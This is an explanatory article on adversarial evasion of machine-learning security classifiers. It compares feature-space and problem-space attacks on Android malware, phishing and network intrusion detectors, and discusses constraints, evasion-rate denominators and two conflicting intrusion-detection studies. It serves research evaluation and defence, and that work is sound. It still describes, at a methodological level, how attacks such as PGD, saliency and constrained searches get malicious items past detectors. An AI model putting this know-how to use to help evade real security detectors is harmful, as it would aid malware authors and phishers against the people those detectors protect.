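# How Much Feature-Space Evasion Results Overstate the Success of Real Attacks on Security Classifiers

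## What is the difference between changing a feature vector and changing a real attack?

A security classifier is a program that uses machine learning to sort files, network connections or web pages into malicious and benign. In an evasion attack, someone changes a malicious item so that the classifier labels it benign. Researchers usually report an evasion rate, which is the share of initially detected malicious samples that the classifier labels benign after the attack.

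A detector first computes a list of numbers, called the feature vector, from each object it receives, and its classifier works only on that list. The problem space is the set of real objects the detector receives. In a problem-space attack, the researcher changes a real object and lets the detector extract the features again. In a feature-space attack, the researcher alters the numbers in the vector and passes them straight to the classifier. Only the problem-space attack produces an object that a criminal could send to a victim.

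### From object to verdict

An Android app is a package containing compiled code and a manifest, a file that declares the app's components and the permissions it wants. DREBIN, a 2014 detector that later attack studies often target, searches the code and manifest for strings such as permissions, function calls and network addresses, and gives every possible string its own entry in the vector. The entries are binary. A binary feature is 1 if the app calls a given function at least once and 0 if it never does, whereas a statistical feature might hold the number of calls (Han, Mandujano and colleagues, 2023, *The Android Malware Handbook*). DREBIN multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant b, h(x) = w·x + b, and classifies the app as malware if the total is above zero.

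In feature space, the easy way to lower that total is to set every entry with a positive weight to 0. If every entry in the vector is 0, it describes an app with no screen, background service or function calls, and no working malware looks like that. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) wrote a nearly empty app for their experiments in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, and even that app had three entries set to 1, for its main screen and the two declarations that let a user launch it.

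A network flow is a summary of one conversation between two machines, with fields such as the protocol, the number of packets and the number of bytes. The public dataset NF-ToN-IoT keeps ten such features per flow. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) used it to train random forests and XGBoost models, which both combine the outputs of many decision trees, to separate attack traffic from benign traffic. They attacked the models by changing each feature independently. But packets have a minimum and a maximum size, so the packet count limits the byte count. A vector with 100 packets and 500 bytes averages five bytes per packet, but the header of an ordinary internet packet alone takes 20. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that their attacks may produce records that "no real flow could generate".

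*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested phishing detectors that compute up to 57 features, 35 from a page's web address and 22 from its HTML, including the length of the address and the presence of a login form. A logistic regression, random forest or neural network uses these features to classify the page. The paper's example of an impossible change is setting the address length to 0, since nobody can visit a page that has no address. Changing the length from 40 to 20 may be realizable, because a phisher can register or obtain a 20-character address. A change is realizable if a working object with its malicious function intact corresponds to the altered vector. Apruzzese and colleagues rightly insist that such an object sometimes exists, even though a feature-space attack need not produce one.

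### Why the path runs one way

The feature mapping converts an object into a vector. Pierazzi and colleagues write it as a function φ from the problem space Z to the feature space X, so that an object z has the vector φ(z) = x. A feature-space attack finds a change δ such that the classifier labels x + δ benign. To turn this into a real attack, the attacker has to find an object z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ, and for most security detectors there is no procedure for finding one.

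The mapping is hard to reverse partly because it discards information. A 1 in DREBIN's vector shows that a function call occurs somewhere in the app, but not where, how often or with what arguments. Many different apps therefore share one vector, and an attacker can't tell from the vector which one to build. A worse problem for the attacker is that some vectors, like the three impossible ones above, correspond to no object at all. *Tarallo* (2025), a paper on evading detectors that monitor the behaviour of Windows programs, restates the point for executables and adds that adversarial malware has to be a valid program that runs.

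The mapping also usually has no derivative, which attacks on neural networks use to calculate how a small change to the input would change the output. With images, the whole chain from input to score is differentiable, so an attacker can calculate how to change each pixel. Software can't be adjusted by such small amounts, since an app either requests a permission or does not. The attacker can therefore calculate only how the feature vector should change, and then has to search for a way to change the object itself by modifying it, extracting the features again and checking whether the score has moved the right way.

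*Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, a survey by Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021), compares malware with images to explain why results from one field do not carry over to the other. An image is a grid of numbers in a fixed format, so an altered grid is easy to convert back into a picture. Windows detectors have no common input format. One may use raw bytes, another the header fields, and another the sequence of system calls, so an attacker who does not know which of these a detector uses has no feature mapping to invert. The survey also warns that a file built from an evading vector may still be detected. Such a file often only comes close to the target vector, because keeping it valid unintentionally changes other features.

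### What a real attack has to satisfy

Pierazzi and colleagues collected the requirements on a problem-space attack under four headings, which earlier papers had mentioned only piecemeal:

- Available changes: the attacker can use only modifications that some tool can make automatically to the object, for instance adding code to an app but not removing any.
- Preserved function: the changed object must still do its malicious work, which researchers check with tests because no general method can prove two programs equivalent.
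- Plausibility: a person who inspects the object should take it for an ordinary member of its kind.
- Survival of preprocessing: the change must still be there after any clean-up that happens before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Some requirements of a real attack can be written as rules about the feature vector. If the attacker can only add code, binary features may change from 0 to 1 but not back. If a flow uses UDP, which lacks TCP's control flags, its TCP flag fields must stay empty. These rules are called domain constraints, and an attack that obeys them without producing an actual object is a constrained feature-space attack. It falls between an unconstrained change to the vector and a real attack, and how close it comes to a real attack depends on how many of the rules the researcher included. Other requirements cannot be expressed in the vector. Pierazzi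 and colleagues give the example of program size, which an attacker may want to keep close to that of benign apps even though the detector does not measure it.

An attack can also meet one requirement and fail another. In 2017, Grosse and co-authors evaded Android detectors by only adding entries to the manifest, which keeps the malware working. Pierazzi and colleagues object that a simple check for permissions the code never uses would remove those entries.

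### Budgets and attacker knowledge

Nearly every feature-space study limits how far the vector may move, and this limit, called the perturbation budget, has two main forms. One caps the number of features that change. Grosse and co-authors set this cap at 20, so an attacker may flip 20 entries but must leave thousands untouched. The other caps the largest change to any single feature, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Rajhans and Khawarev set ε at 0.3 standard deviations, so all ten features of a flow may shift at once, each by no more than that amount. This second form makes no sense for DREBIN's binary features, because every flip has size 1 and the limit therefore either forbids all flips (ε < 1) or allows all of them (ε ≥ 1).

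For images, the budget is meant to keep the change too small for a person to notice. That purpose doesn't apply to network flows, because nobody looks at their feature vectors. A malware author may be able to add hundreds of features to an app, as long as it still runs and raises no suspicion, but be unable to change one particular feature even slightly. So a budget is a measure of how much change the researcher allowed, and it reveals little about how hard the attack would be to carry out.

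Researchers also make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its features, learned parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, as Ling and colleagues define it, the attacker knows only the detector's output for a given input. Gray-box attacks fall anywhere in between. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also divides evasion attacks into white-box and black-box. The boundaries between these categories are not strict. For example, the black-box attacker of Pierazzi and colleagues still has a rough idea of what kind of features the detector extracts, and Apruzzese and colleagues study phishers who know a few of the features but can never query the detector.

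How much an attacker knows about a classifier is separate from whether the attack could be carried out on a real object, so a black-box attack may still be unrealistic. Three of the five attacks that Rajhans and Khawarev ran are black-box, and all three alter feature vectors without checking that a real flow or page could match them. The Android attack of Pierazzi and colleagues assumes a white-box attacker but produces real apps.

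### Why so much work stayed in feature space

The methods for changing feature vectors came from image recognition. One of the best known, the fast gradient sign method, computes x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L), where x is the original feature vector, x′ is the changed one, L is the classifier's error, and ∇L is the slope of that error with respect to each feature. It moves every feature by the full budget, ε, in whichever direction increases the error. The formula applies equally to pixel brightness and packet counts, so a researcher with a trained neural network and a table of features can run it in an afternoon.

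Researchers often have only a table of features, without the original attacks. Ling and colleagues report that security companies treat raw malware files as private property and rarely release them. Most public phishing datasets do not let researchers modify the original pages, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, and the pages go offline quickly, so no one can collect them later. Files of network flow records contain summaries of the traffic but no packets.

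Building a modified app takes longer than changing a feature vector, and it can fail. In experiments by Pierazzi and colleagues, finding a good change to the vector took almost no time. Building the modified app took under 100 seconds in most cases and up to about 33 minutes in the worst ones, and a complete run of the experiments took about a month. Their code-rewriting tool also failed on between 10.5% and 26.7% of the apps, depending on the setting.

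Many studies have tested attacks only in feature space. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning over six years. About 40 of them dealt with malware, and many of those changed only feature vectors. In phishing, Apruzzese and colleagues listed 14 earlier attack studies from 2016 to 2021. Eight changed only vectors, five changed real pages or addresses, and one did both but on different datasets, so its two results cannot be compared. *PhishLang* (2024), which presents a phishing detector, reports that research has since moved towards attacks that change the page itself. Some work still stays in feature space, such as the unconstrained attacks of Rajhans and Khawarev from July 2026.

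Apruzzese and colleagues defend the feature-space studies on different grounds. An attacker who has broken into the device where a detector runs could overwrite the vector directly, and then it would not matter whether any real page matches it. This argument holds for that attacker, but Apruzzese and colleagues themselves consider such a break-in very unlikely in phishing. The ordinary phisher or malware author controls only what arrives at the detector, so it still matters whether a real page or file could produce the altered vector.

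### What can happen on re-evaluation

Repeating a feature-space attack with real objects may lower its success rate, leave it about the same, or raise it. If the rate falls, the feature-space figure overstated the threat. Apruzzese and colleagues found all three outcomes in 2022. On the XPhish dataset, detectors that used only HTML features missed every phishing sample when the attack overwrote those features freely, but held up much better when the changes had to go through a valid page. For some random forests on the same data, real page changes were about as effective as vector changes that followed the rules of a valid page. A neural network trained on a second dataset, Zenodo, was less robust to changes to the actual pages than to vector changes that followed those rules.

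Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a problem-space attack on an object can exist only if a feature-space attack on its vector exists too, assuming that the constraints on the vector allow everything a real attacker could do. Under that assumption, the theorem suggests that feature-space results can only overstate the success of real attacks. A cap of 20 features breaks the assumption when a real attacker can add 50, so the third outcome doesn't contradict the theorem.

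The theorem is also about whether an evading vector exists, while a study measures whether one algorithm found it. That difference can be very large. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked the same XGBoost phishing detector with two black-box algorithms, both limited to a budget of 0.3 standard deviations. The detector's accuracy, averaged over all budgets up to that limit, was 0.98 under one algorithm, practically the same as with no attack, and 0.36 under the other. The weaker algorithm estimates slopes by making tiny changes to the input, but a model made of decision trees gives the same output across each small region, so the estimated slope is nearly always zero. If the study had used only that algorithm, almost any competent attack with real pages could have outdone the feature-space figure.

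## How can the overstatement be measured?

The overstatement is F − R, in percentage points, where F is the evasion rate of an attack on feature vectors and R is the evasion rate of an attack that produces real objects, both measured against the same detector. If 90% of samples evade as vectors and 56% evade as real objects, the overstatement is 34 points. If R is larger than F, the result is negative and the feature-space attack understated the threat.

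The same two rates also give a ratio, F/R, which is about 1.6 here. Both the ratio and the difference are useful, because a fall from 90% to 82% and a fall from 10% to 2% are each 8 points, but the first removes less than a tenth of the successful attacks (a ratio of 1.1) and the second removes four-fifths (a ratio of 5). When R is zero, the ratio is undefined and only the difference can be used.

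### What must stay the same

F − R isolates the effect of realizability only if the two attacks are otherwise alike, with the same samples, detector, attacker knowledge, budget and number of queries.

Feature-space and real-attack success rates can unintentionally be computed on different samples. For example, the code-rewriting tool used by Pierazzi and colleagues failed on some large apps made for older versions of Android. A feature-space rate would include those apps, but a success rate computed over the apps the tool finished rewriting leaves them out.

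Feature-space and real attacks may be measured on different detectors because some attacks cannot run on every detector. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, studied a random forest that detects Windows malware. One of their attacks was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step many times and keeps the total change within a budget. A random forest has no gradient, so they ran PGD on a separate neural network. This suited their goal of producing examples to retrain the forest, but an evasion rate measured on the network would not be comparable with one measured on the forest.

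Feature-space attacks and real attacks often differ in how much the attacker knows about the classifier. If a white-box attack changes the feature vectors and a black-box attack changes the files, part of F − R comes from the black-box attacker knowing less.

The budgets of feature-space and real attacks are hard to match because they use different units. A feature-space study limits how far the feature vector can move. AIMED, the real-file attack that Dyrmishi and colleagues used, applies ten modifications to a Windows program, with no preset distance for how far they move its vector. One fair solution is to create the modified files first, measure how far their vectors moved, and allow the feature-space attack at least that distance.

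The number of times an attacker may submit a sample and read the detector's output, called the number of queries, can determine the result by itself. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested five neural networks that detect botnet traffic, using a search that scores new candidates at every iteration. After 100 iterations, one network still detected 94% of the botnet samples and another detected 41%. Both fell below 40% at 200 iterations and to zero at 1,000, while two of the others did not weaken.

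### Four procedures, with an invented example

Building real objects is slow, so researchers often estimate R from vectors. A hypothetical example shows how much the results can differ. A detector catches 1,000 malicious samples, and an unconstrained feature-space attack gets 900 of them labelled benign, so F is 90%.

The easiest method is to check the 900 evading vectors against a list of domain constraints and count every vector that violates one as a failed attack. If 600 do, 300 remain and the success rate drops from 90% to 30%. But this shows only that those 600 vectors were impossible. The attack was run without the constraints, and a small change might have made many of the 600 valid and still able to evade the classifier.

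*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi et al., 2021) reports an extreme case for a neural network trained on CTU-13, a dataset of botnet and ordinary traffic. PGD fooled the network on all 389 botnet samples, but every resulting vector broke a constraint, so discarding the invalid vectors leaves an evasion rate of zero. A search that accounted for the constraints evaded the same network on 100% of the samples.

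Projection moves each invalid vector to a nearby one that satisfies the constraints, and the detector then scores the result. Suppose that 150 of the 600 invalid vectors still evade after this repair. Adding the 300 that were valid from the start gives 450, an evasion rate of 45%.

This figure depends heavily on the repair program, which may search for the closest valid vector without using the detector's score. In a 2021 study, Simonetto and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial solver, to repair PGD's botnet vectors. All of them became valid, but none still fooled the network. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports much better results with a different method on different data. Its repaired vectors fooled a neural network about as often as plain PGD did, with roughly a tenth of the constraint violation of the next-best attack.

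Projection also enforces only the constraints that researchers have specified. The intrusion-detection experiment in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves attack flows towards the average benign flow and then projects them into a plausible range. This prevents negative byte counts and fractional packets, but the paper acknowledges that an attacker might still be unable to produce the resulting flow.

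The researcher can also rerun the attack so that it accepts only vectors that satisfy the constraints, instead of repairing invalid ones afterwards. In the example, this gets 800 samples, or 80%, past the detector. The rate is much higher than after projection because the attack can choose any valid vector within the budget, even one far from the invalid vector it would otherwise have chosen. The 2021 search by Simonetto and colleagues starts from copies of the original sample, which satisfies the constraints because it came from a real object. The search mutates and recombines the copies and keeps those that do best on the detector's score, the distance from the original and the extent of any constraint violations.

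The last procedure is a full problem-space attack, in which the researcher builds each object, tests that it still works and extracts its features again. In the example, the researcher tries this for the 800 samples and builds 700 objects, of which 560 evade. That is 56% of the original 1,000 samples, or 80% of the objects built.

The detector catches the other 140 because keeping those objects valid changed additional features, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. They write the finished object's feature vector as x + δ + η, where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η holds the side effects. For example, adding one function call to an app may require importing other code that the call depends on. If a detector like DREBIN gives x + δ a score of −0.1, just on the benign side of zero, and the side effects add 0.3, the finished app scores 0.2 and counts as malware.

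Side effects can also lower the score, unless the feature-space attack has already pushed it as low as the constraints allow.

| Procedure (invented figures) | Samples that evade | Evasion rate | Difference from 90% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard invalid vectors | 300 | 30% | 60 points | 3.0 |
| Project and score again | 450 | 45% | 45 points | 2.0 |
| Rerun inside the constraints | 800 | 80% | 10 points | 1.1 |
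| Build the object | 560 | 56% | 34 points | 1.6 |

Only the bottom row gives the overstatement. Discarding and projecting overestimate it in this example, and rerunning underestimates it. Of the 34 points, 10 were lost to the constraints, 10 to objects that the researcher could not build, and 14 to side effects.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, found a similar pattern on one real detector. They trained CatBoost, a model made of decision trees, on four features from the GeNIS intrusion dataset, then attacked 737 flows that it had classified as malicious. HopSkipJump, a black-box attack from image recognition, caused the model to label all 737 benign, but without constraints it put values as high as 247,739 into columns that can hold only 0 or 1. When they penalized invalid and distant vectors, the score fell from 100%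 to 0.14%. When they instead repaired the vectors by rounding numbers and keeping one category active, the figure was 48.3%. A2PM, an attack suited to tabular data, reached 84.5%. They sent no real traffic, so there is no figure for the last procedure.

Silva and colleagues get the 0.14% by multiplying the full 100% by a weight that shrinks with distance, here about 0.0014, so it is not a count of surviving flows. They also combine several measures into a robustness score out of 100. In the worst case, the detector scored 73 against the discounted unconstrained attacks but 13 against the attacks adapted to tabular data. They point out that someone who tests with unsuitable attacks may conclude that a weak detector is robust.

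### How the denominator changes the answer

The success rate for the same 560 evading objects depends on how samples that the detector already missed are counted. Suppose the invented detector received 1,200 malicious samples and missed 200 of them before any attack. Leaving those 200 out gives 560 of 1,000, or 56%. Counting them as successful evasions gives 760 of 1,200, or 63%. Counting them in the total but not as successes gives 560 of 1,200, or 47%.

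The 56% is the proper evasion rate, since an attacker has no reason to alter a sample that already gets through. The feature-space experiment in *Tarallo* likewise uses only the 2,708 malware samples that its target detected. For the same HopSkipJump run, Silva and colleagues report both an attack success rate of 100% and a misclassification rate of 73.7%. The lower rate is calculated over all 1,000 flows in the test, including 263 that the model already labelled benign.

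Many papers instead report robust accuracy, the share of samples that the detector still classifies correctly under attack. Subtracting it from 100% counts samples that the detector already missed before the attack as evasions. The correct conversion divides the drop in accuracy by the accuracy before the attack. In the example, detection falls from 83.3% of the 1,200 samples to 36.7%, and (83.3 − 36.7)/83.3 gives 56% again.

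Failed builds matter even more, because they account for the difference between 56% and 80%. The 100% success rate that Pierazzi and colleagues report for their Android attack covers only the apps that their tool could finish. Counting the rest as failed attacks would lower it to between 73.3% and 89.5%. They attribute the failures to bugs in a research prototype, so it is fair to expect a higher rate from a better tool. But the experiment achieved only the lower rates, so a study should report its success rate both with and without failed builds.

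A similar choice is whether to count vectors that the projection program cannot repair as detected or drop them from the total. If 250 of the 600 invalid vectors in the example cannot be repaired, counting them as detected gives the 45% in the table, while dropping them gives 450 of 750, or 60%. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) counted them as correctly classified, reasoning that a vigilant system could reject such inputs. For PGD on phishing data, these vectors made up about 40% of the total. A system could reject those inputs, but the attacker might have found a valid input for the same sample.

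### When the feature-space rate is an upper bound

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack on an object with feature vector x exists only if some change δ permitted by Ω makes the detector label x + δ benign. Here Ω is the set of feature constraints that follow from what a real attacker can do.

They prove this by contradiction, but it can also be proved directly. Suppose a valid modified object z′ evades the detector, and let δ be its feature vector minus x. Correctly stated constraints permit every change that a valid modification can cause, so they permit δ. The detector labels x + δ benign because x + δ is the vector of z′. Therefore, δ is a solution to the feature-space attack.

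The existence of an evading vector doesn't guarantee a real attack. A second theorem in the same paper provides that guarantee only if the attacker can also produce an object for every vector that Ω permits. An attacker who can set each pixel of an image independently can do this, but side effects usually prevent it for software.

To get from single objects to evasion rates, let P* be the share of detected samples for which a valid evading object exists, and F* the share for which a permitted evading vector exists. The theorem gives P* ≤ F*. Studies, however, report what an attack found, and an attack cannot find what does not exist. *Phantomware* (2026) puts this formally for malware: if a detector catches every valid variant of a file, no attack algorithm can succeed on it. So R ≤ P* and, for a feature-space attack inside the constraints, F ≤ F*. Combining these gives

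R ≤ P* ≤ F* and F ≤ F*.

Both measured rates, F and R, are at most F*, but this doesn't show which is larger. F is guaranteed to be at least R only if F = F*, meaning the feature-space attack finds an evading vector whenever one exists. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on attacks against industrial intrusion detectors, credits Pierazzi and colleagues with explaining why feature-space rates "systematically overestimate" realizable ones. The theorem supports a weaker claim, because it allows the two rates to be equal and does not cover feature-space attacks that miss existing evading vectors.

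The upper bound fails if the constraints are too tight, because a real object may then have a vector that the feature-space attack was not allowed to use. Sheatsley and colleagues distinguish sound constraints, which accept only valid vectors, from complete ones, which accept all valid vectors and which the bound therefore needs. The constraints they learned from training data rejected 1.7% of the genuine test records in a network dataset and 0.45% in a phishing dataset, so they were not complete. Constraints that are too loose leave the bound valid but may make it too high to be informative.

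A budget that is too small has the same effect as constraints that are too tight. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how far each attack moved a malware file's vector, relative to the distance from that file to the nearest correctly classified benign one. The average was 0.02 for PGD and 42.26 for AIMED, the attack on real files. Their feature-space attacks had a distance limit of 0.1, far below the largest distance AIMED reached, which prevented them from finding many of the vectors AIMED produced.

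If the optimizer is weak, the feature-space evasion rate may not be an upper bound on real attack success, even when the constraints and budget are right. In experiments by Simonetto and colleagues (2024), a neural network for detecting phishing URLs caught 93.6% of phishing samples before any attack. It still caught 91.9% under an older gradient attack, but only 10.9% under an improved one with the same constraints and budget. The attacks therefore succeeded on about 2% and 88% of the samples the network had originally caught. If real phishing pages had evaded the network half the time, the older attack would have understated the threat by 48 points and the newer one would have overstated it by 38.

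In the 2021 study, an attack that ignored constraints succeeded on 11.25% of samples against a random forest that detects phishing addresses, while the search within the constraints succeeded on 31.89%. The unconstrained attack had more vectors to choose from, so its lower rate can only be due to a weaker search. The same problem appeared in the 2026 tests by Silva and colleagues, where a black-box attack that estimates gradients produced no adversarial examples, with or without constraints, against the detector that A2PM evaded 84.5% of the time.

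### Questions to ask about a published evasion rate

- Did the researchers change vectors or real objects? If they built objects, did they test that these still did their malicious work?
- If they changed vectors, did they discard the invalid ones, project them, or run the attack inside the constraints from the start?
- Where did the constraints come from, and do all the genuine samples in the dataset satisfy them?
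- What is the rate a percentage of? Samples missed before the attack, failed builds and unrepaired vectors may each be in or out of the total.
- Could a real attacker change the features by more than the budget allowed?
- Did a second algorithm, or the same one with more iterations, do any better? If nobody tried, a low rate is weak evidence that the detector is robust.
- Where a study compares vectors with real objects, did both attacks have the same samples, detector, knowledge and number of queries?
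- Which detector and dataset did the researchers use, and how old are they?

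## Why did two studies of intrusion data reach opposite answers?

Ryan Sheatsley led two studies of whether domain constraints protect an intrusion detector, both using the NSL-KDD dataset. In the first, *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), the attacks obeyed the rules of network protocols and still evaded the detectors more than 95% of the time. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that constraints do not appear to make a domain robust. A year later, *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* concluded that constrained domains are "inherently more robust" than unconstrained ones such as images. The 2022 journal version of the first paper, *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, kept the original conclusion.

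NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of a dataset from 1999. Each record describes one connection by 41 features, including its protocol, service, the bytes sent each way, a few facts read from the payload, and rates calculated over groups of recent connections. A record is either benign or one of four kinds of attack: denial of service, probing, a break-in from outside, or a local user gaining administrator rights. The traffic was already two decades old when the two studies used it, so their results are weak evidence about current detectors. The disagreement still matters because newer studies involve the same choices of rules, attack and counting.

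### Protocol rules and a saliency attack

The 2020 study built its rules around the transport protocol, which is TCP, UDP or ICMP, because the protocol determines much of the rest of the record. Each rule has the form

x uses protocol k ⇒ x₁ ∈ Y₁ and x₂ ∈ Y₂ and … and xₙ ∈ Yₙ,

where Yᵢ is the set of values that feature i may take under that protocol. To fill in these sets, Sheatsley and colleagues used a simple test: a protocol permits a feature if at least one training record has both. TCP's list came to 112 entries, UDP's to 27 and ICMP's to 29. The lists can be longer than 41 because the protocol, service and connection status each expand into one binary column per possible value, which makes 123 columns in all.

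The attack adapts the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Approach, an older attack from image recognition. For every feature, it calculates how a small change would move the detector's score for "benign" and its combined score for the other classes. Among the features that would move the two scores in opposite directions, it changes the most influential one. It repeats this until the detector classifies the input as benign or the budget runs out. The original version could only raise features or only lower them in a given run, whereas the 2020 version picks the better direction for each change.

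After each step, a separate routine checks the change against the protocol lists. Suppose the attack changes a UDP flow's service from TFTP to FTP, another file-transfer service, to make the flow look more benign. FTP is only on TCP's list, so the routine switches the flow to TCP, sets every column that TCP does not permit to 0, and restricts later changes to TCP's list. Because the routine adjusts other features to make the attack's change legal instead of rejecting it, these rules are fairly easy to satisfy.

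Sheatsley and colleagues trained five neural networks, each on a separate fifth of the NSL-KDD training data, and did the same with UNSW-NB15, a 2015 dataset with more modern attacks. The attacker had white-box access. In the journal version's tables, the NSL-KDD networks labelled 99% or 100% of the attempted flows benign, and all five UNSW-NB15 networks labelled 100% benign. The same attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of the images in two image datasets, which have no protocol rules. In this comparison, protocol rules did not protect the detectors.

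The denominator in this study is close to the proper one for an evasion rate. One tabulated NSL-KDD run started with 11,272 test records. Sheatsley and colleagues left out 4,856 benign records and 2,532 attacks that the detector already labelled benign, then attacked the other 3,884. The detector was weak to begin with, since it missed 39% of the attack records before anyone changed them.

The attack changed 4.18 features on average in that run, including those that the checking routine had to change. This was reported as 3.39%, so the count is out of the 123 columns, not the 41 original features. Two changes appeared in nearly all the adversarial examples: setting the service to IRC, a chat protocol, and raising the number of operations on access-control files. Records with either trait are mostly benign in NSL-KDD, and the detector had evidently learned to treat both traits as signs of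 benign traffic.

The near-perfect rates also depend on white-box access. When the researchers gave other kinds of classifier the successful NSL-KDD examples made against one of the neural networks, decision trees mislabelled 25% to 41% of them and nearest-neighbour classifiers 17% to 44%.

### Five random features

An attacker cannot control some features of a flow, such as how long a reply takes, and others may be essential to the attack. Sheatsley and colleagues froze random sets of features instead of trying to identify these, and measured how often evasion still succeeded by changing the rest.

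They trained a new network on all of the NSL-KDD training data and picked the attack records it classified most confidently, up to 100 for each kind of attack. One kind had only 17 correctly classified records, so the total was 317. For each possible number of frozen features, they tried up to 1,500 random combinations, which produced about 17.7 million adversarial examples. The success rate started to fall noticeably when the attacker could change only about 12 of the 41 features. When the attacker could change only five, it was slightly under 50%.

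Ordinary records might have evaded detection more often than the confidently classified ones used in this test, which must change more before the detector classifies them differently. The random choice of features is a bigger problem, because the features a real attacker can change are not a random sample and may be more or less useful for evasion than average. The average over random sets is good evidence that the detector's weaknesses are spread over many features, but it doesn't show that someone who controls a particular five features could evade the detector half the time.

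### Rules learned from the data

The 2020 method needs an expert to choose the protocol as the feature to build rules around. In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues criticized this reliance on an expert and replaced the expert with an algorithm that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. The algorithm starts with every rule it can express and deletes any rule that a genuine record breaks.

For example, suppose records have two features, the protocol (TCP or UDP) and the service (SSH, DNS or NTP), and the training data contains four combinations: SSH over TCP, DNS over TCP, DNS over UDP, and NTP over UDP. The algorithm deletes the candidate rule "the protocol is TCP or the service is DNS" because NTP over UDP violates it. It keeps "the protocol is TCP or the service is DNS or NTP", which all four combinations satisfy and which forbids SSH over UDP. It also keeps "the protocol is UDP or the service is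 SSH or DNS", which forbids NTP over TCP. Together, the two remaining rules accept exactly the four combinations in the data.

Sheatsley and colleagues used the most permissive version in their experiments, in which each rule may name only one value per feature, to give the attacker as much freedom as possible. They proved that rules with more values per feature accept fewer records, until at the extreme they accept only the training data. In the example above, there are six possible one-value rules, such as "the protocol is TCP or the service is DNS", and at least one of the four records breaks each of them. The algorithm would therefore learn no rules and accept SSH over UDP.

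Real records have more features, so the algorithm keeps more rules. It kept 5,330 for NSL-KDD and 1,995 for the study's second dataset, which describes 5,000 phishing and 5,000 legitimate web pages. For continuous features, the rules refer to ranges of values. Sheatsley and colleagues checked that the rules reproduced some facts known to experts, such as that a rejected TCP connection has transferred zero bytes.

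But the learned rules may miss most violations. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) learned rules of the same kind from bank marketing data, then altered genuine records to break known relationships. For example, a client whom the bank had never contacted before cannot have a result from a previous campaign. The rules accepted 99.1% of the genuine records but caught only 7.9% of the violations. So a vector can easily pass such rules and still be impossible.

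The rules also err in the other direction, rejecting 1.7% of genuine NSL-KDD test records and 0.45% of genuine records in the phishing dataset. These rates are low for ordinary records but could be higher for unusual records that are still possible, because the training data contained fewer such records that could have eliminated a wrong rule. Adversarial examples tend to be unusual, so the rules may wrongly reject a larger share of them.

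### Class bounds and repair

A modified feature vector can satisfy every rule for valid traffic yet no longer describe an attack. The 2021 study therefore added bounds for each class. In a modified attack record, each continuous feature must stay between the lowest and highest values seen for that type of attack, and each categorical feature must take a value seen for that type. In the paper's illustration, denial-of-service floods have packet rates between about 0.75 and 1.0 on a normalized scale. A modified flood has to stay in that range, so it could be mistaken only for benign traffic with similarly high rates.

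This is a sensible precaution, and the 2020 study had nothing like it. But the bounds apply to each feature separately, so a vector can satisfy all of them and still combine values that never occur together in a working attack.

Sheatsley and colleagues then ran the gradient attack PGD, which ignores the learned rules, and repaired the invalid results with a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical statements. For each adversarial example, they counted how many rules each feature's value satisfied and let the solver change only the 20% of features that satisfied the fewest. That is at most two of the 11 NSL-KDD features or two of the ten phishing features. The solver tries values for these features, backtracks when it reaches a contradiction, and stops when all the rules hold. It does not use the detector's output, so a repair can undo the evasion.

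They also designed an attack, Constrained Saliency Projection, to suit this kind of repair. Like PGD, it takes many small steps, but each step changes only the most influential feature.

On both datasets, at least 60% of the PGD examples were invalid after more than ten iterations, with a maximum of 82%. At ten iterations, at most 10% of the saliency attack's examples were invalid, compared with nearly 60% for PGD. The solver could repair nearly all of the saliency attack's examples, but it failed on about 40% of the PGD examples for phishing.

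The form of the rules explains much of this difference. A record satisfies a rule if at least one of its features has the value the rule specifies for it. Changing one feature therefore breaks only the rules that the record satisfied through that feature alone. PGD changes all the continuous features at once, by up to 0.35 of their range after 35 iterations, so it can remove every match that satisfied a rule.

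In the other main result, repairing the PGD examples restored up to "34% of model accuracy". This comes from the phishing data, so the two papers' opposing headline figures come from different datasets. Sheatsley and colleagues do not specify whether they mean 34 percentage points or a relative increase, but points seem more likely. Ben-Tov and colleagues report that 60% of the PGD examples in the 2021 study were both valid and misclassified, which leaves an accuracy of 40%. If both figures describe the same stage of the attack, a rise of 34 points means that accuracy was about 6% before the repair, which is plausible for a white-box attack with a large budget. A relative rise of 34% would mean that it was about 30%.

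### Why the results differ

The two studies differ in more ways than their titles suggest.

| | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD features | 41 | 11 |
| Other security dataset | UNSW-NB15 | Phishing pages |
| Source of the rules | Protocol lists | Learned from the data |
| Protection of the attack's function | None in the main test | Bounds for each class |
| When the attack applies the rules | After each change | At the end, by repair |
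| What counts as success | An attack labelled benign | Any wrong label |
| Main attack | Saliency | PGD |

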